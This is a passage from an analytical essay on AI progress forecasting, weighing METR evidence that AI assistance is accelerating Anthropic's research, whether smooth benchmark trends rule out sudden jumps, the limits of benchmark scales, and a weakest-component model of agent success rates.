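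Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR's investigators ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause of the acceleration. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it but couldn't explain why it lasted. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough estimate that AI assistance accounts for 80 percent of the acceleration. Researchers still use the models mainly as assistants, so people continue to supply the components that AI lacks. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that finding, and Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence from the public version.

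AI well short of the most powerful kind is already speeding up research, as Christiano expected of a slightly worse version. This favours him on that point, but it doesn't test his prediction about world output, and it leaves open whether a last component could speed research up far more.

### What a smooth trend can rule out

METR's time horizons and Epoch's index have risen smoothly since 2019, and no single advance has moved either by close to ten years' worth of progress. At a doubling time of seven months, a ten-year jump would have multiplied the time horizon by more than 100,000.

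Seven years without a ten-year jump is weaker evidence about the future. If the chance of such a jump were the same every year, that record would be compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a chance as high as 35 percent a year. A lower estimate has to come from the wider history of technology, where such jumps are rare, or from an argument about how AI works.

Steady progress can also come before a jump. In the table, output in the field whose new component arrives finished is 10, 12, 14 and 16 before it jumps to 50. A field in which every component improves by 2 a year would show the same first four numbers. Only measuring A, B and C separately, as in the tests of individual parts described in the previous section, could distinguish the two fields before the jump. Similarly, a smooth loss curve can hide many sudden gains because it is an average.

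The scales used to measure progress are another source of doubt. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmarks can rank models but can't measure how much better one is than another. A small step in score might be a large step in ability, or the reverse. Time horizons come closest to a natural unit, but equal steps on a logarithmic scale of hours needn't be equal steps in usefulness. An index can therefore rise in a straight line while a valuable ability appears for the first time.

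Benchmarks may leave out the weakest component. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark trends with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. From June to October 2026, the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time in real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly than projections from METR's chart implied. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring tidy tasks that a computer can mark. If so, benchmarks measure the stronger components, while the skills needed for messier tasks hold back real work. Progress would then be slower now, with a larger gain to come if those skills improved quickly.

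Byrnes's forecast is harder to test in this way because it concerns an algorithm that current graphs of AI progress don't include. Steady progress in language models is only weak evidence against it, but would be stronger evidence if the models gained the abilities he expects them never to have.

The gain from fixing the weakest part can be estimated for current systems. Suppose the project described earlier, which needs OpenAI's agents to monitor training runs, launch them and write code to serve models, succeeds only as often as the agents do at their weakest task. If the agents suddenly became perfect at writing serving code, the project's success rate would rise from 25 to only 35 percent, because launching runs would then be their weakest task. If they also became perfect at launching runs, it would rise to 79 percent. On these figures, perfecting one skill would add little, and a large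 jump would require improving several weak skills at the same time.
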